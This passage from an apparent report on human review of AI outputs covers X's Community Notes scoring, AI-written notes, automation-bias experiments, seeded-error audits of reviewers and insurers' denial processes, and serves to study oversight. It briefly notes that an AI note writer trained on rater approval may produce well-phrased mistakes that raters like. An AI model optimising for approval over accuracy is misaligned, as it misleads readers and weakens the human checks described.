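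A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. X instead uses a model that predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is after the model has accounted for the other terms. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model has no data on anyone's politics and infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past. In practice, these viewpoints follow the left-right divide closely.

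The model chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. X displays a note only if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets some further conditions. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes a simplified version of the model, in which a note counts as not helpful if *i*ₙ is −0.08 or below and needs more ratings if *i*ₙ is between −0.08 and 0.40.

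In the following example, 40 people rate each of two notes. Each person's viewpoint is +1 or −1, and *μ* + *i*ᵤ is 0.2 for everyone.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with viewpoint +1 | 30 of 30 find it helpful | 15 of 20 find it helpful |
| Raters with viewpoint −1 | 0 of 10 find it helpful | 15 of 20 find it helpful |
| Helpful ratings overall | 75% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | about 0.5 | 0 |
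| Note term, *i*ₙ, before penalties | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Note term, *i*ₙ, after penalties | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Displayed | No | Yes |

For note A, the model has to predict 1 for one side and 0 for the other:

0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1

0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0

The solution is *i*ₙ = 0.3 and *f*ₙ = 0.5. Much of the support for note A therefore counts as agreement with its viewpoint, which leaves too little for the note term. Note B's average rating is 0.75 on both sides, so viewpoint explains none of it, and the full 0.55 above the baseline goes to the note term.

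The penalties used in the fitting pull every value towards zero, and they weigh five times as heavily on note terms as on viewpoints. This matters most when only one side rates a note. If the ten critics had never seen note A, the remaining ratings would determine only the sum *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ, which is about 0.8. The penalty is smallest when most of that sum goes into viewpoint, which leaves a note term of about 0.13. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, explains that a note needs helpful ratings from people with different viewpoints to get a high score.

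The penalties also hold back good notes that few people have rated. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with the same support as note B needs 24 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were waiting for more ratings and had failed only on the note term. A third had ratings good enough to pass, but not enough ratings. An extra "helpful" rating can lower a note's score if it comes from someone the model predicted would like the note.

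X displays roughly one note in ten, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. By then, about 80% of the engagement with the post has typically happened, so a note that halved the remaining engagement would reduce the total by only 10%. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note as soon as its ratings are stronger in every respect than those of several notes that X has already displayed. In a test on past data, among the notes that both systems displayed, this rule displayed them a median of 0.9 hours sooner than X did.

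Opposing camps can also agree on a note that is wrong, while a correct note on a divisive subject may never win over both sides. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) studied a year of X's data and concluded that the features that make people trust the system also limit it on polarising topics. Organised groups can interfere too. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could keep targeted helpful notes off the site.

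### AI-written notes rated by people

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose Community Notes. A program must first pass automated quality checks on 50 notes, and it may submit more each day if contributors rate its notes highly. The notes are labeled as AI-written, and contributors rate them like any others. No AI-written note appears under a post without contributors' approval, so their rating is a form of human-in-the-loop review.

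The R Street Institute compared all AI and human notes over the first seven months. Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). De, Slaughter and colleagues made a similar comparison for a later period (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

| Study | Period | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
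|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

Li and Bakker's result probably differs from the others mostly because of which posts and ratings they compared. Only about half of the posts had a human note as well as an AI one, and posts that attract human writers may also attract more raters. On the posts with both, most human notes came first, because the AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and having fewer ratings lowers the AI notes' scores. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, averaging 0.21 against 0.18 for human notes.

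The AI's early advantage may shrink as it writes more notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer run by X's own team. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed. In the four main feeds, X displayed the AI writer's notes on only 8% to 10.5% of the posts it covered, although some of those notes were still collecting ratings.

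AI hasn't made the raters much faster. In R Street's data, the median time from writing a note to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be chance. But AI can write the note sooner. On posts where X's AI writer and someone else both proposed a note, X's writer was first 60% of the time.

The effect on raters' workload is larger. R Street counted 304 ratings for each AI note displayed and 908 for each human one. Miller and colleagues report that X's AI writer produced 52% of displayed notes, while its notes received only 22% of all ratings. It uses fewer ratings partly because it deletes its own notes when early ratings, sometimes just three, suggest that they will fail. Fewer ratings also mean that fewer people have looked at each note, so some of the saving may come from reduced scrutiny.

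There is much less evidence on accuracy, because these studies mostly measured what raters thought of the notes. On posts with both kinds of note, critical raters in Li and Bakker's study tagged AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%), but were much more likely to call AI notes unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%). R Street gives the example of an AI note on a post about a discussion at a security conference. The note correctly stated that a public figure was at the conference in Germany, which was irrelevant to the post's point. Miller and colleagues recount a 2024 study in which doctors judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, but it was published before X allowed AI writers.

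X also trains its AI note writer on notes that people found helpful in the past. This teaches the AI what raters like, and a rater who doesn't open the source may like a well-phrased mistake. Such a mistake could now spread widely because a few programs write so many of the notes. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception.

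In February 2026 X began letting raters suggest changes to AI-written notes as well as judge them. An AI model drafts a note when an experienced contributor flags a post, then selects which of the raters' suggestions to use in the next version. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these collaborative notes. Later versions scored higher than first drafts, so the suggestions seem to have helped, but X displayed only 1.8% of the notes. The median note had five raters, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Many of the notes were on posts that had no other note, and those posts may also have been harder to correct.

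### What AI fact-checks do to readers

Even an accurate fact-check is useful only if it helps readers tell true claims from false ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested this by showing Americans true and false political headlines, some with fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but was unsure about most of the true ones and called some of them false.

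On average, the AI fact-checks did not significantly improve people's judgement of which headlines were true, while fact-checks written by people did. Readers believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had wrongly labelled them false. They also believed false headlines more when its fact-check expressed uncertainty, perhaps because they took this as a sign that the story might be true. Among participants who could choose whether to see the AI's fact-checks, those who chose to see them were more likely to believe false headlines, though people who choose to look may differ from those who don't.

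That model is long obsolete, and a better one would mislabel fewer headlines. Newer models also seem to persuade a wide range of people. In Li and Bakker's field test, 42,521 X users rated notes written by AI and by humans, and the AI notes got more favourable ratings from the left, the centre and the right. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrists and smaller on the right. But a favourable rating doesn't show that the reader now judges the post more accurately.

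Notes in general seem to change behaviour. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62%. Both studies relied largely on notes written before AI writers joined. Participants in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment also saw the AI's fact-checks unfiltered, whereas X's users see only the notes that raters have approved. Repeating the experiment with approved and rejected AI notes would show how much the raters protect readers.

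## Interfaces and procedures meant to help reviewers catch errors

X can have dozens of contributors rate a single note, but an employer usually has one recruiter review each résumé, and an agency usually has one editor review each notice. To help that reviewer catch more errors, these organizations have to change what the reviewer sees or does.

Many of these interfaces and procedures work by making reviewers more doubtful of the AI, which can lead them to override correct outputs as well as wrong ones. A trial that measures only how often reviewers rejected wrong outputs can therefore make a useless design look effective.

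### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Doctors have long used *cognitive forcing functions*, steps that interrupt a quick judgement as it is made, such as a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis, or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions. They suspected that people rarely study each recommendation and instead form a general view of whether the AI is any good. Someone who has thought about the case herself can compare her own conclusion with the AI's answer.

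Researchers showed 199 Americans photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. In a quarter of the meals, a simulated AI failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the wrong one. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

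| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy barely changed. By a rough calculation from these figures, when the AI was right, people with the forcing designs found the right ingredient in about 67% of meals, compared with 72% for people without them. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. If the AI had been wrong less than about a fifth of the time, the same gains and losses would have lowered overall accuracy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduced reliance on correct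 predictions.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 participants, particularly those who enjoy such thinking less.

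Trainee teachers were much less likely to be misled by AI advice when they made their own judgment first. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomised 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university and analysed 218. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. When the AI's advice was misleading, those who answered before seeing it chose the right plan and reason 53.5% of the time, against 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, respectively.

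The one-point loss could easily be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a loss of roughly 12 points. The difference matters for AIs that are wrong less often than in the experiment, where half the advice was misleading. If the loss is one point, judging first helps overall whenever more than about 6% of an AI's advice is wrong. With a 12-point loss, that threshold would be above 40%.

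A more accurate AI makes fewer errors for these procedures to catch. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US clinicians a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs. The AI alone averaged 87% on the scoring rubric. Clinicians averaged 75% without the AI, 82% when they gave their own analysis first, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The difference between the last two scores could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Among clinicians who followed the instructions, those who gave their own analysis first took 723 seconds a case, about 15% longer than the 631 seconds taken by those who saw the AI's first.

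### Judging first while the AI gets worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tried the procedure with a malfunctioning AI. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. It was then right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired the audio with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a fault.

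Half the physicians saw the AI's verdict first. The other half classified the sound, then saw the verdict and could change their answer. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the physicians who classified the sound first got 52% right and those who saw the verdict first got 65%, but that difference could be due to chance.

A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported spreads, runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it, so any benefit in that block was probably small.

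The physicians who judged first stayed about as accurate in their initial answers throughout, but they became less confident in those answers and gave up correct ones after seeing the AI's verdict. Only six of the 48 physicians volunteered afterwards that the AI had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly.

They also rejected some correct verdicts. Accepting every verdict in the first block would have given them 90% accuracy, but they scored 81%. So they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct verdicts, depending on how often they caught the one wrong verdict.

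### Showing the AI's confidence

A confidence figure is meant to help reviewers see which outputs need a closer look. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' comparison designs, the screen showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. People who saw this figure did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. A figure such as "70% confident" beside a score doesn't show a recruiter which part of the résumé to check.

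Showing reviewers uncertain outputs can also make their decisions worse. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School on the experiment with 227 radiologists described earlier. AI help worked best when the doctor was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI recommendations made doctors perform worse. Rajpurkar proposed routing cases by the AI's confidence, as discussed above, and showing clinicians its recommendation only when they are unsure.

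### Giving explanations

An explanation helps a reviewer catch an error if she can check it quickly. Suppose the reason given for a model's low score is that the applicant has only six months' experience. The recruiter can check one line of the résumé and find six years. If the reason is "limited leadership potential", she has to assess the whole résumé, and she may just accept the score. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

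*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, compared three kinds of GPT-4 output by having 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A plain diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was significant.

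| Output | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's mistakes. It helped more than the list, which may have made the options look complete, but radiologists who saw a plain diagnosis rejected wrong ones about as often as those who saw the reasoning. Part of the reasoning's advantage over the plain diagnosis must come from the AI itself, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. One analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but another, limited to cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, found no significant effect. Each figure in the last column rests on only a few cases.

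In some studies, explanations have failed to protect reviewers from AI errors. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment where AI explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong.

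Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step outputs averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain ones. For 400 résumés, the same difference would add about 50,000 words, or roughly three and a half hours of reading.

### Warning about particular cases

A warning can direct a reviewer's effort to the outputs that most need checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

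One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a coloured signal for each case. According to the trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces under the same title, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 rated their confidence in each recommendation. The signal was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

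Physicians shown the accuracy figure and the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. Because the two cues always appeared together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

The planted errors may have been unusually easy for the models to flag. GPT-5.1 generated the recommendations and was also one of the three raters. It could recognise an error that a researcher had inserted but might well approve one of its own, and the other two models may share some of its mistakes. An employer that copied this design would need to test the warnings on errors its own model makes. The extra model calls cost money, and every false alarm takes up the reviewer's time.

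### Why the warning helped and judging first did not

The two trials differ in nearly every respect, so the contrast between their results doesn't show that warnings are generally better.

| | Warning trial | Heart-sound study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 72 AI-trained physicians | 48 physicians and final-year students |
| What the tested group got | An accuracy figure and a signal for each case | A chance to answer before seeing the AI's verdict |
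| Information about the AI's accuracy | A reminder that it makes mistakes | A claim of 96%, which soon became false |
| Wrong AI outputs | Half, planted by researchers | From one in ten to all |
| Evidence | Written case histories | Sound recordings and images |
| Outcome | Score for diagnostic reasoning | Right or wrong classification |

The most likely explanation is that the warning gave physicians new information about the AI, while judging first gave them none. Suppose a physician would classify 80% of heart sounds correctly by herself and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

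(0.96 × 0.2) / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) ≈ 86%

Given that belief, she should give up her own answer. If she knew that the AI's accuracy had fallen to 60%, the same calculation would give a 27% chance that the AI was right, and she should keep her answer. Recording a judgement shows her that she disagrees with the AI, but she needs to know how reliable the AI is to decide whose answer to use. A red signal gives her some information about its reliability in the case she is reviewing. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

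Whether judging first helps may also depend on the evidence reviewers have. A physician who reads that a patient has no fever can point to that line when ChatGPT proposes an infection. She has less to point to when she thinks she heard a murmur and the AI's verdict is just "normal". The trainee teachers, who did benefit from judging first, worked from written scenarios and had already chosen a reason, and nobody had told them that the AI was 96% accurate.

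The outcome measures aren't equivalent either. The reasoning score in the warning trial also gave credit for listing evidence for and against a diagnosis and for sensible next steps. A physician prompted to think harder could therefore score higher without correcting a wrong diagnosis. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign each physician's cases to four conditions: judging first, a warning, both or neither.

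### Easier corrections and required reasons

Reviewers let more errors through when disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, as Beck and colleagues found when they made people type in the correct figure. An employer can reduce the difference by letting recruiters flag a score with one click and work out the right one later. An editor could stop a notice the same way, before rewriting it. Making objections easier also produces more weak ones, which someone has to sort out.

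Letting reviewers correct part of an output also helps. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which splitting an AI's data analysis into editable goals and assumptions made the analysis easier for people to check and steer. In the same way, a recruiter could correct "six months' experience" and have the score recalculated, instead of disputing the total score.

Many organisations require a reason for each override, which makes accepting the output the easier choice. Requiring a reason for every decision removes that imbalance, but at 30 seconds each, 400 résumés would add more than three hours of work. Giving a reason also doesn't guarantee independent thought. Every participant in Yan's experiment had to choose a reason, yet those who saw misleading advice before making their own judgement copied both its plan and its reason 46.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% when people judged first.

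The employer might get better results by asking the recruiter to name one fact in the résumé that counts against the AI's score. She couldn't answer by copying the AI's explanation, although she could still pick a trivial fact to get past the screen.

### Training and accountability

Training is meant to teach reviewers to recognise errors before they encounter them at work. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which forcing functions raised accuracy more than teaching doctors about their biases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians with AI training were still susceptible to flawed advice.

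Experience alone may not teach people that an AI is wrong. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. The treatment actually worked equally well for everyone in one experiment and for nobody in the other. Physicians saw which patients recovered, but most still gave the treatment more often to the "sensitive" patients and rated it as more effective for them. Recruiters get even less feedback on their decisions, so their training needs to include cases with known answers, drawn from the mistakes their employer's own model makes.

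Holding reviewers accountable is cheaper than training them, but telling airline pilots that they were accountable for their performance had no significant effect in the flight simulations described earlier. It also matters what an organisation holds reviewers accountable for. If a recruiter has to defend only her overrides, her safest course is to accept every score. It would be fairer to judge her on cases with known answers, because she could have got those right with the evidence she had.

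### A second independent reviewer

A second reviewer might catch what the first one misses, but how much this helps depends on whose decision stands when they disagree. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with 500 errors, and a reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong outputs and makes 2% of the right ones wrong. It assumes that all reviewers are equally good and make their mistakes independently.

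| Rule for changing an output | Errors missed | Errors added | Total | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 200 | 190 | 390 | 10,000 |
| Either of two can change it | 80 | 376 | 456 | 20,000 |
| Both must agree to change it | 320 | 4 | 324 | 20,000 |
| A third settles disagreements | 176 | 11 | 187 | 20,612 |

Letting either reviewer change an output catches the most errors but leaves more errors in total than a single reviewer would. An agency might still prefer that rule if a needless correction to a notice does little harm and a false statement does a lot.

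Two reviewers are unlikely to miss errors independently of each other. Suppose nobody could recognise 30% of the errors from the file, and each reviewer catches six in seven of the rest. One reviewer then catches 60% of all errors, and two catch about 69%, rather than the 84% they would catch if their misses were independent. To catch the remaining errors, the second reviewer would need different evidence, such as a phone call to the applicant's former employer.

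The second reviewer also shouldn't see the first one's answer. Everett and colleagues observed this problem with an AI as the second reviewer. When the AI was given the clinician's answers before producing its own analysis, its diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. A person shown a colleague's verdict may also be drawn towards it, as the Greek teachers were.

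### Testing a checkpoint with seeded errors

An employer cannot learn from any of these trials how well its own recruiters catch its model's mistakes. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound study, Neely (2026) recommends that executives insert known errors into the cases, measure how often reviewers catch them, and set thresholds at which the AI must defer.

Suppose an agency plants 100 errors in AI-drafted notices and its editors correct 60. If *d* is the detection rate and *n* the number of planted errors, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

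*d* ± 1.96 √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*) = 0.60 ± 0.10

The true rate is therefore probably between 50% and 70%. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the editors caught all 100, it would give a margin of error of zero, although a true rate of 97% would produce a perfect result about once in 20 tests. The interval is also too narrow if a few editors handled all the notices and differ a lot in skill.

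The agency also needs controls, which are outputs that experts have verified as correct. Without them, an editor who changed every output would get a perfect score. Many controls are needed because editors rarely change a correct output wrongly. If editors spoil 2 of 100 controls, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. With a detection rate of 60%, full review would then start to correct more errors than it introduces at an AI error rate somewhere between 0.4% and 10%, a range too wide to be useful. If they spoil 20 of 1,000 controls, that range narrows to between 2% and 5%.

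An average can hide a serious weakness, so the agency should plant several kinds of error. In this made-up result, the editors again correct 60 of 100.

| Planted error | Corrected, out of 20 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | 19 | 75–100% |
| Altered quotation | 14 | 46–88% |
| Outdated figure | 13 | 41–85% |
| False link between two true facts | 10 | 27–73% |
| Missing condition | 4 | 6–44% |

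The editors are worse at noticing missing conditions than invented references, and the difference is clear even with only 20 errors of each kind. More time to look up references would do little to help them notice missing conditions.

Results can differ just as much between reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. When the suggestion was right, all three groups rated about 80% correctly.

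An employer should also compare results by applicant group. It could plant unfairly low scores on résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. If recruiters correct 35 of 50 such scores for men and 25 of 50 for women, the gap is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 39. Detecting a 10-point gap reliably would take about 370 planted errors in each group. This tests whether recruiters correct individual scores equally often for both groups, but it doesn't replace an audit for biased patterns.

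How an organisation plants errors can distort the test results. If it puts 100 into a week's 500 cases, reviewers will meet errors far more often than usual and probably look harder. Spreading the same 100 over 10,000 cases adds only one percentage point to the error rate. The errors should resemble the model's real ones, so past audits and complaints are good sources. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. The organisation also needs a reliable way to remove every planted error before a false sentence reaches the public or an invented applicant takes a real applicant's interview slot.

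### Why a low override rate proves little

Many organisations record only how often reviewers change the AI's output. Leaving aside cases where a reviewer replaces one wrong answer with another, and with *e* as the AI's error rate and *f* as the wrongful override rate, the override rate is

*o* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Very different combinations of *e*, *d* and *f* give the same result. In each column below, reviewers change 100 of 10,000 outputs.

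| | Good AI, careful reviewer | Poor AI, inattentive reviewer | Good AI, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 90 | 91 | 1 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 10 | 9 | 99 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong outputs after review | 20 | 918 | 198 |

A manager who sees only the 1% can't tell these situations apart. Frequent disagreement doesn't prove that the review is good either. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI identified every confirmed case of a serious heart-valve disease. Cardiologists working alone had misdiagnosed 20.6% of those cases. Their reporting changed little after they saw the AI's assessment, and they were wrong whenever they disagreed with it about a severe case.

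Seeded errors and controls make the override rate informative, because they supply estimates of *d* and *f*. The organisation can then estimate the AI's error rate on ordinary cases:

*e* = (*o* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If reviewers correct 60% of planted errors, wrongly change 2% of controls (correct outputs included for comparison) and override 4.9% of ordinary outputs, the AI's estimated error rate is about 5%. With 1,000 controls, uncertainty about the 2% rate alone means the estimate could range from about 3% to 6%. If the override rate later falls to 3%, the model may have improved or reviewers may have stopped looking for errors. Testing the reviewers with a new set of planted errors can help determine which happened.

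## Time, authority and skill in review work

A recruiter who corrects 60% of the errors planted to test her this year may correct far fewer next year, even if she is just as conscientious. Her employer can double the number of résumés she reviews, make it harder to overrule the model, or give her so little practice judging résumés without the model that she forgets how. The records would look the same, because her name would still appear beside every decision.

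### Minutes per case

Time is the easiest of these conditions to measure. If *N* cases arrive each day and *R* reviewers each have *M* minutes for checking, then

minutes per case = *RM* / *N*

Suppose the council that drafted the notice about vapes publishes 60 such notices a day, and two editors each have six hours for checking. They have an average of 12 minutes per notice. The vape notice contained seven claims and took 28 minutes to check, at four minutes per claim. At that rate, the editors can properly check only about 25 notices a day. If a proper check catches 60% of errors and a quick read catches almost none, the overall detection rate falls to about 25%. Properly checking every notice would take five editors.

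Organisations have a reason to leave out review time when they measure how much time automation saves. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. The bank would do better without the agent, but it can report only the three minutes. Hall also expects companies to cut reviewers over time, because paying for both agents and people costs more.

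### Cigna's bulk denials

In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags pairs that are not on an approved list. A doctor then signs the denial.

In 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported on internal documents that it had examined with The Capitol Forum. The documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

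One Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she spent six hours a day on reviews over about 40 working days, she had at most seven seconds for each claim. Cigna's dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a request for approval before treatment, according to a later ProPublica story reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. Some of the company's doctors complained that even this was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, the 121,000 claims would have required 34 doctors over the same period. A bill for a blood test may need less time than a request for surgery, but even at 30 seconds each, the claims would have required four doctors.

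The process seems to have saved money only because nobody read the files. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Reviewing each claim properly would probably have cost more than that.

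Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, received one of Cigna's PxDx denials for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the records and found it justified. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals could correct few of the mistakes.

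Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that speeds up payment for common, low-cost treatments. It added that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Whether or not the software counts as AI, a doctor with 1.2 seconds can't check a simple rule any better than a complex model.

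### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth is about authority as well as time. The company's subsidiary naviHealth reviews nursing-facility stays for members of Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run part of the US health programme for older people. A tool called nH Predict uses records of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay. Patients and their families allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors to deny coverage.

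According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), only doctors deny coverage, and they do so without relying on the tool. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve a stay but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors.

Even on this account, the tool could affect decisions, because coordinators use its estimates to help decide when to review a patient's stay. If an estimate leads a coordinator to schedule the review for day 14 instead of day 20, a doctor could end coverage six days sooner without seeing the estimate.

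InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news site STAT that managers had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's prediction, or about five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. A coordinator with that target would have almost no room for her own judgement, even if her job description allowed it. No court has ruled on whether the report is accurate.

The evidence on denial rates is also inconclusive. UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cited in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). Because naviHealth's staff and its tool arrived together, the increase can't show which of them caused it. A follow-up letter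 from the subcommittee (2026) also describes very high denial rates for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals. The court accepted that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for those hospitals, so something else must explain the rates there.

### What the courts have decided

As of early September 2026, no court had ruled in either case on whether the insurer broke the law. The table lists the plaintiffs' claims separately from the judges' decisions.

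| | Cigna | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Main allegation | Doctors sign denials in bulk without a proper review | nH Predict takes the place of doctors' decisions |
| Company's answer | The software matches codes after treatment | Only doctors deny coverage, without relying on the tool |
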